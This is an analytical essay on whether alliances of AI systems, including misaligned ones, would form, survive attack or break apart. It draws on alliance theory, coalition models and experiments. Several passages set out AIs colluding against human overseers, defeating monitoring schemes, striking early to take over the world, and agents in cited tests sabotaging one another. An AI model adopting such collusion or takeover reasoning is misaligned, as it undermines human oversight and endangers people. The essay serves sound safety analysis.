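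Suppose an attacker has a force of 3 and a wealth of 1, and each member has a force and a wealth of 1. Against a single member, the attacker wins 75% of the time and gains 0.5 on average. Against ten allied members, it wins only 23% of the time but gains 1.5 on average. The alliance makes its members safer from any one attack, but it also gives the attacker more reason to try, because the average gain is three times as large.

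This result assumes that the odds of winning are proportional to force and that the attacker does not mind risk. If the odds instead follow the square of each side's force, which gives the larger side a greater advantage, the same attacker has nothing to gain from attacking an alliance of nine or more. A 77% chance of losing everything might also deter a cautious attacker. But an alliance that grows by taking in rich, poorly defended members is a better target than one that spends more on defence as its wealth grows.

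### Joining against the strong

In international relations, states are said to balance when they join forces against the strongest or most threatening power, and to bandwagon when they join the stronger side. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Kenneth Waltz argued that states use power mainly as a means to security, and so prefer the weaker of two coalitions. Smaller states, he wrote, "flock to the weaker side; for it is the stronger side that threatens them". He later applied the same reasoning to alliances. In a passage quoted in Randall Schweller's *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994), he expects opposition when one state "or coalition of states" has too much power.

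The reader who predicted a "natural counter-coalition" of misaligned AIs made much the same claim about machines. The partly aligned AIs would ally first, because they share a concern for humanity. The misaligned AIs lack that common ground but would ally out of necessity. The reader's main example was the democracies and the Axis in the Second World War.

Stephen Walt disagrees with Waltz about what causes balancing. In *Testing theories of alliance formation*, Walt (1988) argues that states unite against the most threatening power, which need not be the strongest. How threatening a state is depends on its power, its distance, its ability to attack, and what others think it intends.

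The world wars support Walt's argument. In the First World War, Britain, France and Russia had 27.9% of the world's industrial production, against 19.2% for Germany and Austria. After the United States joined and Russia left, the share held by Germany's opponents rose to 51.7%. In the Second World War, the United States, Britain and Russia outspent Germany on defence by roughly 4.5 to 1. If strength alone provoked opposition, other states should have joined Germany. Walt argues that they opposed it because, though weaker, it was more aggressive and therefore more dangerous.

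Those figures also weaken the reader's example. The Allies of the Second World War came together in response to Germany's aggression, so they were the counter-coalition. The Cold War is a better guide to what happens when a strong alliance already exists. By the late 1980s, the United States and its allies had more than three times the economic output of the Soviet Union and its allies, and China had moved towards the stronger side.

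Weak states sometimes resist a threatening neighbour even without a promise of help. In 1946 Iran faced Soviet pressure and a rebel government in its province of Azerbaijan. Its prime minister, Qavam, first tried concessions, including giving three cabinet posts to Iran's communist party. In October the Shah ordered him to dismiss the communists. The United States was then offering little more than advice to rely on the United Nations, and it announced a sale of military equipment only later that month. Walt's *The origins of alliances*, which covers the Middle East from 1955 to 1979, also finds that states join together against threats more often than they ally with the threatening power.

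If AIs behave like Walt's states, an alliance could reduce the hostility it provokes, for instance by limiting its means of attack and letting outsiders inspect them. Both are harder for software than for armies. Distance gives little protection to systems on the same network, and an AI needs similar skills to defend a computer and to attack one, so outsiders may assume the worst. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey for the Cooperative AI Foundation, notes that uncertainty about others' abilities and aims can lead to costly fights that both sides could have avoided. It adds that more capable AI may not solve this, because the parties have strategic reasons to keep their abilities and aims private.

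Waltz claimed that states choose the weaker side provided that it can become strong enough to deter an attacker. When resistance is hopeless, they have less reason to oppose the stronger side, and some will join it. An alliance of AIs would therefore be in most danger while it is strong enough to frighten outsiders but weak enough for them to defeat together. If it survives that period, some former enemies may ask to join.

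An alliance can respond to an excluded rival by admitting it, but each new member leaves the remaining outsiders weaker and more exposed. If the alliance stops recruiting before everyone has joined, those still outside have more reason to fear it than they did at the start. The alliance also has to trust its new members, some of whom may have been planning to fight it.

How states have behaved is only a rough guide to how AIs would behave. Walt's evidence comes from a small number of countries. Also, a state that loses a war often survives in some form, while an AI may expect its rivals to delete it. That expectation could make an AI outside the alliance resist harder, or submit sooner in the hope of being spared.

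### Striking before it is too late

The blogger titotal, who doubts that an early AI could easily take over the world, describes why an AI might attack long before it is ready. In titotal's model, every AI aims to take over the whole world for its own purposes. Over time, an AI becomes more able to defeat humanity, but people also build more AIs that it will have to defeat afterwards. If the AIs are evenly matched, an AI's overall chance of success is its chance of defeating humanity divided by the number of AIs.

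Suppose an AI's chance of defeating humanity starts at 1% and doubles every year, while the number of rivals grows by half. Its overall prospects improve by a third each year, so it waits. After about six and a half years its chance against humanity reaches 100%, and delay only adds rivals, so it attacks. If instead its chance grows by half each year while the number of rivals doubles, its prospects fall by a quarter each year, so it does best to attack at once, even with a 1% chance. The weakest and slowest AIs therefore have the most reason to attack early, and titotal expects people to see a stream of failed attempts.

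An alliance changes these incentives. titotal suggests that members who share what they know could grow faster than new rivals appear, which would let them wait. They might also destroy any AI that refused to join. But outsiders would then have reason to act sooner, since their chances fall with every month the alliance grows. In another of titotal's scenarios, one AI comes close to victory and all the others unite to defeat it, with humanity's help. An alliance in the lead could face the same response.

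The assumption that every AI wants everything is a strong one, but an outsider with modest aims could also decide to strike early. Suppose it would have a 40% chance of defeating the alliance today and a 10% chance next year. Count victory as 1 and defeat as 0, and suppose that being left in peace is worth 0.5 to the outsider. If it thinks the alliance will leave it in peace with probability r, and will otherwise attack next year, waiting is worth

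0.5r + 0.1(1 − r).

An attack today is worth 0.4 to the outsider, so it attacks unless it is at least 75% sure that the alliance will leave it alone. An alliance with no hostile plans may still face an attack because it cannot convince a frightened outsider that it has none.

Stronger defences make this worse, because they reduce the outsider's chances next year but not today. Slower growth helps, because the outsider has less to lose by waiting. If its chance next year would be 30% instead of 10%, it needs to be only 50% sure that the alliance is peaceful to hold off. Hammond and colleagues name the inability to make believable promises of peace as one of the main causes of costly conflict. If AIs turn out to be better than people at making such promises, early strikes should be less common among them than among states.

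Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues that put language models in charge of eight simulated nations. Arms races developed quickly even from a neutral start, and all five models escalated in some form even though peaceful options were available. Those models are now old, and players in a war game may act more aggressively than they would in an ordinary task. But the study shows that agents can end up in an arms race even when none of them was assigned the goal of conquest.

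### How likely is a dedicated opponent?

A dedicated opponent is the hardest outsider to deal with. A strong defence may persuade it to wait for a better moment, but only because it must survive to achieve its goal.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of advanced AI, does not expect such opponents to arise by accident. In a forum debate about whether people could turn superintelligences against each other, he argued that AIs can gain from cooperating unless their goals are exact opposites, or related in some equally strange way. If someone could build two AIs with exactly opposite goals, at least one might have a reason to betray the other. But that would take far more control over an AI's goals than current training methods allow.

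Another participant replied that unrelated goals are enough to cause conflict. Two AIs with different long-term plans for the universe both need its matter and energy, so their alliance will last only until one can overpower the other. On this view, the fight will waste very little and end with a single winner.

A reader called TekhneMakre pointed out that competing for the same prize differs from having opposite goals. Imagine that an enemy will destroy two AIs unless they cooperate, and that if they survive, a coin toss will decide which of them gets the universe. An AI that values getting the universe at 1 and anything else at 0 will cooperate, because cooperation is worth 0.5 to it and death is worth 0. Now suppose that the two AIs have exactly opposite goals, so that each values the other's victory at −1. Cooperation is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0, the same as death, so neither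 AI gains anything from joint survival.

AIs with unrelated goals can become enemies, and may fight to the end if one can remove the other with few losses. But neither would give up resources just to see the other fail. They are opportunists or early strikers that want a very large share of resources, and an alliance could still deter them if attacking it would cause them large enough losses.

Hammond and colleagues support Yudkowsky's claim that complete opposition is rare. They write that in the vast majority of real dealings, the parties' aims are neither identical nor completely opposed, and that situations in which one side can gain only what the other loses appear to be few. They describe a world where agents mostly act for people and firms. AIs with unintended goals might differ from each other more, but their goals are still very unlikely to be exact opposites by chance.

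Anthropic has shown that agents can easily behave like enemies just because their tasks are incompatible. It assigned three copies of the same model to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about each other. All the models it tested quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage each other's work. Yet 98% of the runs with the model Mythos 5 ended in a truce, though sometimes only after one agent had locked the others out. Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled. The agents that accepted a truce were not dedicated opponents, but for a while the agents they sabotaged could not have known that.

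Someone could also build a dedicated opponent. Researchers already train systems with exactly opposed goals to play games such as Go, although those goals do not extend beyond the game. A builder might only need to give a capable agent the sole task of bringing down a particular alliance, whereas Yudkowsky's example requires an AI whose goal is the exact reverse of another's.

A hostile government, a competing firm, or people who want to keep AI under control might oppose an alliance of AI systems. Many safety proposals use one AI to watch another, and Hammond and colleagues warn that these proposals fail if the two collude. An overseer trained to find and break up collusion would be a dedicated opponent of any secret alliance among the AIs it watches, and most people would want it to succeed.

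Even if dedicated opponents are rare, a large enough population of outsiders may contain one. Suppose, for illustration, that each outsider independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a dedicated opponent. The chance that there is at least one is about 10% with 100 outsiders and 63% with 1,000. Software is easy to copy, so the number of outsiders could be very large.

One opponent in a thousand would usually be too weak to win alone, but it has an advantage in finding help. Because it wants only the alliance's defeat, it can promise all the loot to opportunists who join it. It can also encourage the fears of rivals the alliance has excluded. A dedicated opponent is therefore more dangerous to an alliance that has made many lesser enemies.

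### More members, more points of entry

An attacker also needs a way in, and each new member may provide one. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of compromising each member of a ten-member alliance, by taking control of it or making it act against its allies. If these chances are independent, the chance of compromising at least one member is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

The damage from a breach depends on how the alliance is built. If members trust each other completely, one breach may be enough to bring down all of them, and each member's risk then rises from 5% to 40%. If the attacker needs to control a majority of at least six, the chance that the whole alliance falls is only about 3 in a million. But there is still a 40% chance of losing at least one member, so even the better design leaves the alliance far from invulnerable.

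Research on today's AI agents suggests that the first design is a realistic worry. Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, argues that securing each agent separately is not enough, because some threats arise only from the way agents interact. A local breach can set off failures throughout a network, whose origin may be hard to trace. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Gu and colleagues in which a compromise spread from one agent to every other agent in simulated networks of up to a million. The number of steps this took grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. If the number of compromised agents doubled at each step, for example, twenty steps would reach a million.

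Groups can also be easier to misuse than single agents. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) gave harmful requests to AI agents working alone or in teams. They tried 13 arrangements in three settings, and teams were more vulnerable in most of them. The table shows the share of harmful tasks that GPT-4o completed alone and the range across six teams, each with a central coordinator.

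| Setting | One agent | Six team designs |
|---|---|---|
| Web browsing | 10% | 3% to 38% |
| Writing code | 9.4% | 14.4% to 25.6% |
| Using a desktop computer | 4.5% | 2.3% to 9.1% |

In web browsing, the worst team completed 3.8 times as many harmful tasks as the single agent, while doing slightly better on harmless ones. An owner who tested only how well the team worked would not have noticed the problem. But three of the six teams in that setting were safer than the single agent, and Hagag and colleagues found no design that was safest in every setting. Their teams belonged to one user, who was also the attacker, so the study does not measure how well an alliance would resist an outsider. It does show that agents that behave well alone may not behave well as a group.

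A group can also be harder to defeat than a single agent, as Hammond and colleagues acknowledge, if its members check each other's work and can carry on without those that fail. Anthropic tested part of this ability by having an agent make decisions about a situation it could not see, using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so a careful agent could notice that one scout kept contradicting the others. When the liar lied more often, Mythos 5 still made about 85% of its decisions correctly, while the accuracy of Anthropic's Sonnet models fell to 62%. More capable members may therefore be better at identifying which ally has turned against them.

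Schroeder de Witt warns that if agents treat every team-mate as a possible traitor, they may destroy the trust that makes cooperation possible, and the best choice for each may be to stop cooperating. An attacker might then break an alliance just by making its members suspect that one of them has been compromised, even if none has.

### When every member has the same weakness

The figure of 3 in a million assumes that the members fail independently. If all ten are copies of one system with the same flaw, an attack that works on one works on all. The chance that the alliance falls is then 5%, whether the attacker needs one member or six.

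A small shared weakness is enough to cause most of the damage. Suppose each member still has a 5% chance of falling, but 1 percentage point of that risk comes from a flaw all ten share, and the rest is independent.

| Chance that the whole alliance falls | Independent members | A 1% shared flaw | Identical copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| One breach is enough | 40% | 34% | 5% |
| The attacker needs six members | 3 in a million | 1% | 5% |

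Similarity among members helps the alliance if one breach is enough to defeat it, because the attacker gets fewer separate chances. But similarity removes most of the protection if the attacker must breach six members. In that case, the 1% chance of a shared flaw makes defeat more than 3,000 times as likely, and adding members would not bring the risk below 1%.

AI systems are likely to share flaws. Hammond and colleagues expect a small number of underlying models to power many of the agents in use, partly because the best models are expensive to train. Those models also learn from overlapping data. Anthropic found that copies of a model make strikingly similar choices even when they have many options. When it started 30 agents together on building a game, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, its agents settled on the same strategy and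 all defected at the same moment.

This similarity should also make acausal trade easier, and so make alliances easier to form. The alliances that are easiest to hold together may therefore be the easiest to defeat with a single attack. Anthropic expects deployed agents to vary more than those in its tests, because they will have different histories and will not all run on its models. An alliance could also deliberately recruit members that differ, but they would find it harder to predict one another.

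## The case that an alliance breaks up from within

An alliance can fail even if nobody attacks it. Once its members have beaten their rivals, some may be strong enough to throw out the others and keep more for themselves. Economists have studied this danger in dictatorships, where no court can make the members of a junta keep their promises to one another. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) lists palace coups and the breakdown of the coalition supporting a regime among the internal threats to its rule.

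In 2008 Egorov and Sonin, with Daron Acemoglu, published a model that predicts which coalitions survive this danger. It supports the view that most alliances are unstable, but also identifies some that hold together without promises.

### Winning and lasting

In the model, each agent has a fixed amount of power that everyone knows. For people this might be soldiers or money, and for AIs, computing power. A coalition's power is the sum of its members' power, and it wins if it has more than half of the total. The winners eliminate everyone else and divide a prize in proportion to their power. But nobody can make a binding promise, so any subgroup with more than half of the remaining power can then eliminate the rest. This can continue until the survivors have no reason to go further. The agents are farsighted, meaning they care only about their final share.

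A coalition is self-enforcing if no subgroup can break away, take over, and then hold together itself. The last condition matters because a farsighted agent will not join a breakaway group that would later eliminate it.

The solution rests on four axioms, or basic requirements:

- Some coalition always rules, and its members come from the agents who are present.
- It has enough power to beat everyone it leaves out.
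- It is self-enforcing.
- Its members cannot get a larger share in another coalition that would also win and last.

Any two winning coalitions have at least one member in common, since each has more than half of the power. Any such member gets a larger share in the coalition with less total power, because its own power is a larger fraction of that total. The ruling coalition is therefore the least powerful one that can both win and last.

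*Power, Sharing Rules, and Stability in Coalition Formation* (Jandoc, 2016) sets out a procedure for finding the ruling coalition. It starts with single agents, which are always self-enforcing because they have nobody to break away from, then checks pairs, groups of three, and so on. A group is self-enforcing only if it contains no smaller self-enforcing group with more than half of its power. The ruling coalition is the least powerful self-enforcing coalition that can beat everyone outside it. If there is none, all the agents rule together.

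### Four agents

Suppose there are four agents, Agents 3, 4, 5 and 10, each named for its power. Their powers total 22, so a coalition needs more than 11 to win. No agent can win alone, and no pair can win without Agent 10. That leaves eight coalitions that can win.

| Coalition | Power | Would it last? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 10 | 13 | No, Agent 10 outweighs Agent 3 |
| 4 and 10 | 14 | No, Agent 10 outweighs Agent 4 |
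| 5 and 10 | 15 | No, Agent 10 outweighs Agent 5 |
| 3, 4 and 5 | 12 | Yes |
| 3, 4 and 10 | 17 | No, Agent 10 outweighs the other two by 10 to 7 |
| 3, 5 and 10 | 18 | No, Agent 10 outweighs the other two by 10 to 8 |
| 4, 5 and 10 | 19 | No, Agent 10 outweighs the other two by 10 to 9 |
| All four | 22 | No, the three weaker agents outweigh Agent 10 by 12 to 10 |

Agents 3, 4 and 5 therefore rule, with 25%, 33% and 42% of the prize. Agent 10, by far the strongest, gets nothing.

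These three hold together even though any two of them could overpower the third. Suppose Agent 4 suggests to Agent 3 that they eliminate Agent 5. They would win by 7 to 5, but Agent 4 would then outweigh Agent 3 and eliminate it too. Agent 3 can foresee this, so it refuses. The weaker member of every other pair has the same reason to refuse, so no two agents turn on the third. The pact between the two best shots in the truel had no third member to provide this protection.

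### Why pairs fail and larger groups are hard to build

Under majority rule, two agents of unequal power never form a self-enforcing coalition, because the stronger one has more than half of their combined power. Two exactly equal agents could hold each other in check, but only until one gained a slight advantage.

Pairs are safer when a takeover requires more than a bare majority. If an agent needed two-thirds of the combined power to overpower its partner, Agents 4 and 5 could form a lasting pair. Among AIs, the threshold would depend on how much easier it is to defend a system than to attack it. But a higher threshold also makes it harder to keep a strong agent out. If winning took 60% of the power at every stage, Agents 3, 4 and 5 could not win with their combined 55%. The same procedure would then select Agents 3, 4 and 10, and leave out Agent 5.

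Under majority rule, two separate self-enforcing coalitions of unequal power cannot merge into a larger self-enforcing one, because the stronger has more than half of the combined power and can eliminate the other and still hold together. A single agent counts as a self-enforcing coalition, so a self-enforcing alliance stops being self-enforcing as soon as it admits or loses one member. Losing a member has this effect because, if the remaining members formed a self-enforcing coalition, they could not have formed one together with the member they lost.

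For agents of roughly equal power, this means that only groups of 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on are stable, where each size is double the previous one plus one. In a group of four, five or six, three members can usually take over. In one of Jandoc's examples, five agents have powers of 16, 17, 18, 20 and 29. The three weakest together have 51 out of 100, so they push out the two strongest. In another example, seven agents have powers between 11.5 and 18. Even the strongest three together have only 49 out of 100, so all seven stay together.

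An alliance of seven would therefore have to form all at once, since it could not grow from three by adding one member at a time. Under this model's rules, the open alliance that Ryo proposed, which any agent can join at any time, would be unstable at most of the sizes it passed through. Its members might be loyal for reasons the model leaves out, such as the fear that a stronger AI will one day punish traitors.

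### Knocking out a member

Suppose Agents 3, 4 and 5 have allied but have not yet eliminated Agent 10, an outsider. If Agent 10 can disable any one of them, the other two have a combined power of at most 9, and it can then rule alone. Even if all three members are completely loyal, the loss of any one can bring down the alliance.

The alliance is this fragile because its members chose the least powerful coalition that could win and last. They had no reason to share the prize with anyone they did not need, so their combined power exceeds the outsider's by only 2, which is less than the power of any member. The alliance could survive the loss of any one member, even Agent 5, only if the outsider's power were less than 7.

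In the model, the stronger side always wins, so members never need a spare ally. If they expected sabotage, they might accept smaller shares in return for one. But a spare ally would make the alliance unstable after the outsider's defeat, for the reason given above. An alliance without binding promises may therefore be unable to be both strong enough to survive an attack and small enough to hold together afterwards.

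Sabotage can help even a weaker outsider. Suppose the outsider has a power of 6 instead of 10. Agents 3, 4 and 5 would still form the ruling coalition, but the outsider disables Agent 5 first. Agents 3 and 4 can still defeat it, by 7 to 6, but Agent 3 will not help because it would be left alone with the stronger Agent 4. The three remaining agents, with powers of 3, 4 and 6, form a self-enforcing coalition, since none has more than half of the total of 13. The attacker joins the alliance and gets 46% of the prize instead of nothing.

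### Bribing a member

Agent 10 could also try to win over one of the allies. With Agent 3 it would have 13 out of 22, which is enough to defeat the other two. But Agent 10 would then outweigh Agent 3 by 10 to 3 and could keep everything, and Agent 3 would have no way to hold it to a deal. Agent 3 should therefore refuse, and so should Agents 4 and 5, for the same reason.

The bribe works if Agent 10 can bind itself to giving 30% of the prize to Agent 3, which gets only 25% from the alliance. Agent 10 would keep the other 70% instead of getting nothing. Commitment can therefore help an attacker break up an alliance, although it is usually discussed as a way to hold one together.

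Agent 3 might accept without fully trusting the promise. If Agent 10 offers half of the prize and keeps its word with probability q, the offer is worth 0.5q of the prize to an agent that does not mind risk. That is better than 25% if q is above 50%. If Agent 10 offers 80%, q only has to be above about 31%. A bigger bribe can make up for less trust, but it also gives Agent 10 more reason to break its word.

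The allies would be safe from bribery if they could bind themselves to each other first. But if everyone can make binding offers at the same time, no deal is secure until somebody signs it. Agent 10 can offer Agent 3 a guaranteed 30%, Agents 4 and 5 can counter with 40%, and Agent 10 can then approach one of them instead. Some group can always improve on a proposed deal, so the core, in the terms used for the truel, is empty.

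A strong outsider might also make itself acceptable by giving up some of its power. In *An Experimental Study of Self-Enforcing Coalitions*, Jandoc and Juarez (2019) suggest this possibility for future research. Suppose Agent 10 permanently reduced its power to 4.9 before any coalition formed. Together with Agents 3 and 4 it would have 11.9, slightly less than the 12 they have with Agent 5, so it would take Agent 5's place. It would then receive 41% of the prize and benefit greatly from giving up half of its power. An AI might try this by deleting copies of itself or handing over computing power, but the others would have to be sure that it had not hidden any.

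### Do people see it coming?

Jandoc and Juarez tested the model on 132 students at the University of Hawaii, in 11 sessions. In each game, three players with powers of 20, 35 and 45 competed for a pot, usually $5. A randomly chosen player proposed a coalition, and its other members voted on it. If it passed, anyone left out was eliminated and the survivors could propose again. Each session had two practice games followed by 12 or 13 for money, and the computer mixed the groups after every game.

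None of the three players had a majority alone, so any two could win together. But the stronger of the two could then take the whole pot. The model therefore predicts that all three will always share it.

The three-player coalition formed in only about 30% of the early paid games and about 40% of the later ones, a statistically significant increase. Most of the first few games ended with one player taking everything. The players did learn as they played. Jandoc and Juarez classified 29% of them as short-sighted in the early games but only 19% in the later ones, and the share whose choices best fitted the theory rose from 41% to 55%.

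Higher stakes may also have made three-way sharing more common. In the last game of each session, all three players shared the pot 62% of the time when it was $50, compared with 40% when it was $5 or $20. The evidence is weak because there were only five $50 sessions. A comparison of whole sessions found no significant difference (p = 0.26), though a regression on the individual games found an effect for the $50 pot.

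The short-sighted players also changed how the others behaved. When players with a power of 35 made the first proposal, 73% of them proposed a two-player coalition with the weakest player. The proposal passed 39% of the time, and in 70% of those cases the stronger partner then took everything. Proposing the pair earned them $2.84 on average, compared with $1.80 for proposing a coalition of all three. Even a player who understood the game perfectly would have had reason to try a betrayal, because enough of the others did not anticipate it.

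Some strong players did stay loyal. In the later games, when a player with a power of 45 proposed a pair with the weakest player and the proposal passed, the pair survived about 60% of the time. Both loyalty and betrayal were less consistent than the theory requires.

### Testing the bribe

Ke, Morath and colleagues (2021) ran an experiment, reported in *Too Big to Prevail*, that comes close to testing the bribe directly. They recruited 240 people at Wuhan University and put them in groups of four, each with one strong player and three weak ones. Each weak player had 4 votes, and the strong player had 7 or 9. As in the example with powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10, the strong player needed only one partner for a majority, and the weak players could win without the strong player only if all three joined.

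In some groups, players agreed on a coalition and a binding division of the prize together. In others, they formed the coalition first and divided the prize afterwards, and the division needed more than two-thirds of the coalition's votes. A strong player with 7 votes had only 64% of the votes in a pair, so the weak partner could block an unfair division. A strong player with 9 votes had 69% and could decide alone. In a third version, players also divided the prize afterwards but could message each other about how they intended to divide it.

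The table gives the share of winning coalitions that consisted of the strong player and one weak partner.

| | Strong player has 7 votes | Strong player has 9 votes |
|---|---|---|
| Binding division | 86.4% | 94.5% |
| Division decided afterwards | 89.1% | 37.0% |
| Division decided afterwards, with messages | 90.7% | 35.4% |

When the division was binding, the strong player, who had 9 votes, nearly always found a partner and gave that partner 32% of the prize on average. A weak player could expect about 33% in a coalition of the three weak players, so the strong player attracted partners without typically offering more. The weak players could also have made binding agreements with each other, but this did little to keep them together, and binding agreements mostly benefited the strong player they might have excluded.

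When the division of the prize was not binding, the three weak players formed the winning coalition 51% of the time, and the strong player's average share fell to about 32%. Strong players with only 7 votes averaged 47%, so having more votes had become a disadvantage. A moderately strong outsider may therefore threaten an alliance's unity more than a very powerful one, because a member that joins the weaker outsider can still defend its share.

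Messages did not restore trust, and the distrust was justified. Among strong players with 9 votes who had named a split of the prize in a message and got into the winning coalition, 56% later proposed to give their partners less than they had promised. On average, they claimed 49% of the prize for themselves in their messages but 70% in their proposals.

Even so, more than a third of the winning coalitions paired a weak player with a strong one who could have taken everything. Those weak players received 26% on average, less than they would have had with the other two weak players but far more than the zero the theory predicts. Some strong players were evidently generous, which gave weak players a reason to take the risk. So an alliance cannot count on its members to refuse every bribe that a careful reasoner would refuse.

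These players started as strangers, not as allies under attack, and they could lose at most a few dollars. An AI that expected its partner to delete it might be much more cautious.

### Would AIs fit the model?

Fixed power is probably the least realistic assumption for AIs, which may be able to copy themselves, acquire more computers or improve their own abilities. Agents 3, 4 and 5 stay allied only while none of them is stronger than the other two combined. If Agent 5's power grew by 10% a month and the others' power stayed the same, Agent 5 would exceed their combined power of 7 in the fourth month and could take over. Agents 3 and 4 might foresee this and want to remove Agent 5 first, but Agent 4 would then overpower Agent 3.

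How the members divide their gains can make this better or worse. Jandoc extends the model by letting the winners add their share of the prize to their power. Dividing the prize in proportion to power leaves their relative strength and the stable coalitions unchanged, while dividing it equally makes the weaker members relatively stronger. In one of his examples, agents with powers of 1.5, 8 and 10 would not normally form a lasting coalition, because the strongest outweighs the other two combined. An equal division of a prize of 3 raises their powers to 2.5, 9 and 11, and the strongest can no longer take over. An alliance of AIs could likewise give its weaker members more of any new resources than a share proportional to their power.

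Defeat might not be final either, since an AI that loses a fight could return from a backup copy. Jandoc finds that coalitions behave differently when the losers survive. A surviving loser can protect a weak ally, because the strongest member still has to worry about who might join forces against it. But survival can also make alliances change constantly. Suppose two weak agents can choose between two strong ones, and each coalition divides its winnings in proportion to power. The weak agents get a larger share with the less powerful of the two, so they join it. Their help makes it the more powerful one, so they then do better by switching to the other.

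Farsighted play seems more likely among advanced AIs than among students, who had to learn the game as they went. The reasoning that keeps three agents together is also short, since each only has to see what would happen after the next betrayal. But intelligence is not enough if the agents are unsure of each other's power, and AIs have reasons to hide their abilities from rivals. If Agent 3 wrongly believes it is stronger than Agent 4, it may agree to help remove Agent 5, and that one mistake could break up the alliance. Later experiments with language models give some idea of how far ahead today's agents look.

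The model's conclusions depend most on the assumption that AIs can't make binding promises. If they can prove to each other how they will behave, even an alliance of two unequal agents could last. A values handshake, in which the AIs merge into one, would leave no separate members to betray each other. But if an outsider could offer the same proof or merger to a single member, that member could safely accept a bribe to betray the others.

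## The case that people are the outsiders

Some writers fear that AIs will find ways to keep their promises to one another. An alliance would then protect its members well but leave people outside it, like C in the truel.

### Twenty superintelligences

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argues that people can safely use AI systems they do not trust by having many of them check one another's work. In the forum debate about this proposal, Yudkowsky replied that it was hubris to expect this of AIs much smarter than people. He argued that if twenty superintelligences can all do better by cooperating than by betraying one another, they will find a way to cooperate, even if nobody can foresee how. They do not have to share a goal, because each only has to estimate how the others think and cooperate with those that are likely enough to do the same.

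Yudkowsky makes the same case in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI, which he last updated in May 2025. In a world with twenty superintelligences and humanity, he sees a "natural and obvious equilibrium" in which the superintelligences cooperate with each other but not with people. He argues that people cannot take part because they cannot reason reliably about a superintelligence's code, and so cannot tell which promises it would keep.

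People might try to divide the AIs by rewarding informers. Suppose twenty AIs plan to take over the world and share it equally, so each would get 5%. People promise a reward to any AI that reports the plan. Allowing for the chance that people break the promise, each AI values it as much as a 4% share of the world. An AI that keeps quiet gets 5% if the other nineteen also keep quiet, and nothing if any of them reports. It should keep quiet only if it is more than 80% sure that all nineteen will. If they decide independently, each of them has to be about 98.8% likely to keep quiet.

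This game has two equilibria: each AI does best to stay silent if they all expect silence, and to inform if they all expect an informer. Yudkowsky in effect predicts that superintelligences would settle on silence, because they would be good at predicting each other and AIs that reason alike do not decide independently. If all twenty were certain to make the same choice, silence would give each of them 5% and informing would give each at most 4%.

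People could offer more, since they start out owning everything, but the AIs also have to believe that people will still be in charge when the reward is due. *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?* is part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It compares the situation to a city of sociopaths governed by a few children, who reward informers from a chest of treasure. The rewards work only until the sociopaths can take the chest. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the temptation to be greatest just before people learn to build a superintelligence that shares their goals, because after that the other AIs would never get another chance.

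Drexler answered that a conclusion this sweeping needed something like a theorem. Yudkowsky did not expect a formal proof, and agreed that some possible set of twenty superintelligences would include a traitor. He thought relatively weak AIs might fail to cooperate, but doubted they could do enough to protect the world from stronger ones built six months later. Drexler thinks they could, by helping people design and build defences in advance, so that any later attacker would face an opponent with far more resources. Yudkowsky's conclusion therefore depends on the AIs being able to predict one another and arriving before people have prepared for them.

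### Systems with little reason to collude

Drexler restated his argument in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025). He asks what would make collusion (secret cooperation against the people in charge) a losing strategy even for a completely selfish superintelligence. He lists six conditions that help collusion and six opposite ones that disrupt it.

| | Helps collusion | Disrupts collusion |
|---|---|---|
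| Number of systems | Few | Many |
| Effect of one refusal | The plan still works | The plan fails |
| Similarity | Shared histories and goals | Different histories, opposed goals |
| Communication | Any system can contact any other | Only a few limited channels |
| Decisions | Repeated, and visible to the others | Made once, and mostly hidden |
| Knowledge of these circumstances | Common to all | Not shared |

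Drexler thinks the conditions in the right-hand column are also good engineering. Anyone who wants reliable answers has reason to get proposals from several different systems and criticism from others. Giving each system only the information relevant to its task, and no memory of earlier tasks, makes its results more stable. He would run large projects the same way, with competing models drafting plans, people choosing among them with advice from other AIs, specialised agents carrying out each step, and separate systems monitoring the work. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a retrospective from around the start of 2026, he sums up the idea as "Intelligence is a resource, not an entity."

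The first two conditions work best together. Suppose each system has a 95% chance of going along with a collusive plan, independently of the others, and one refusal stops it. The plan then succeeds 90% of the time with two systems, 36% with twenty and 0.6% with a hundred. But if people follow the majority instead, a plan among twenty systems is almost certain to succeed. Extra critics therefore help only if each can stop a bad plan alone.

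A critic in the forum debate pointed out that copies of one model would probably all go along or all refuse, and that many models will work over the internet, where it is hard to restrict communication. Drexler replied that he claimed only that some arrangements prevent collusion, and that designers should sometimes treat many copies as a single source. The critic found this standard unhelpful, because people choosing between safety plans need to know how likely each one is to work. Drexler convinced another researcher about large, carefully designed groups, but that researcher expected collusion to be almost certain between just two superintelligences.

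Drexler has a good answer to the claim that superintelligent systems will always collude. But it keeps people safe only if developers build AI the way he recommends and nobody overturns the result with a powerful agent built differently. He accepts that incompetent or malicious people may build something dangerous, so he also wants strong defences. Many of the agents in Anthropic's experiments were copies of one model that met repeatedly and could talk freely, so they fit the left-hand column better than the right.

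### Why people might not reach the table

Thane Ruthenis thinks AIs would ally against people even without a superhuman ability to predict one another. His essay, *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, assumes that no AI cares about people or shares another AI's goals.

Ruthenis first gives two familiar arguments, which he finds plausible but unnecessary. One is that AIs will converge on the same methods as they get better at reasoning, which will let them trade acausally. The other is that they could merge through a values handshake. People could do neither, because they do not know the reasoning methods the AIs would share and could not check whether the merged AI had the goals it was supposed to have. An AI could teach them how to check, but it would gain nothing by adding another party to share with.

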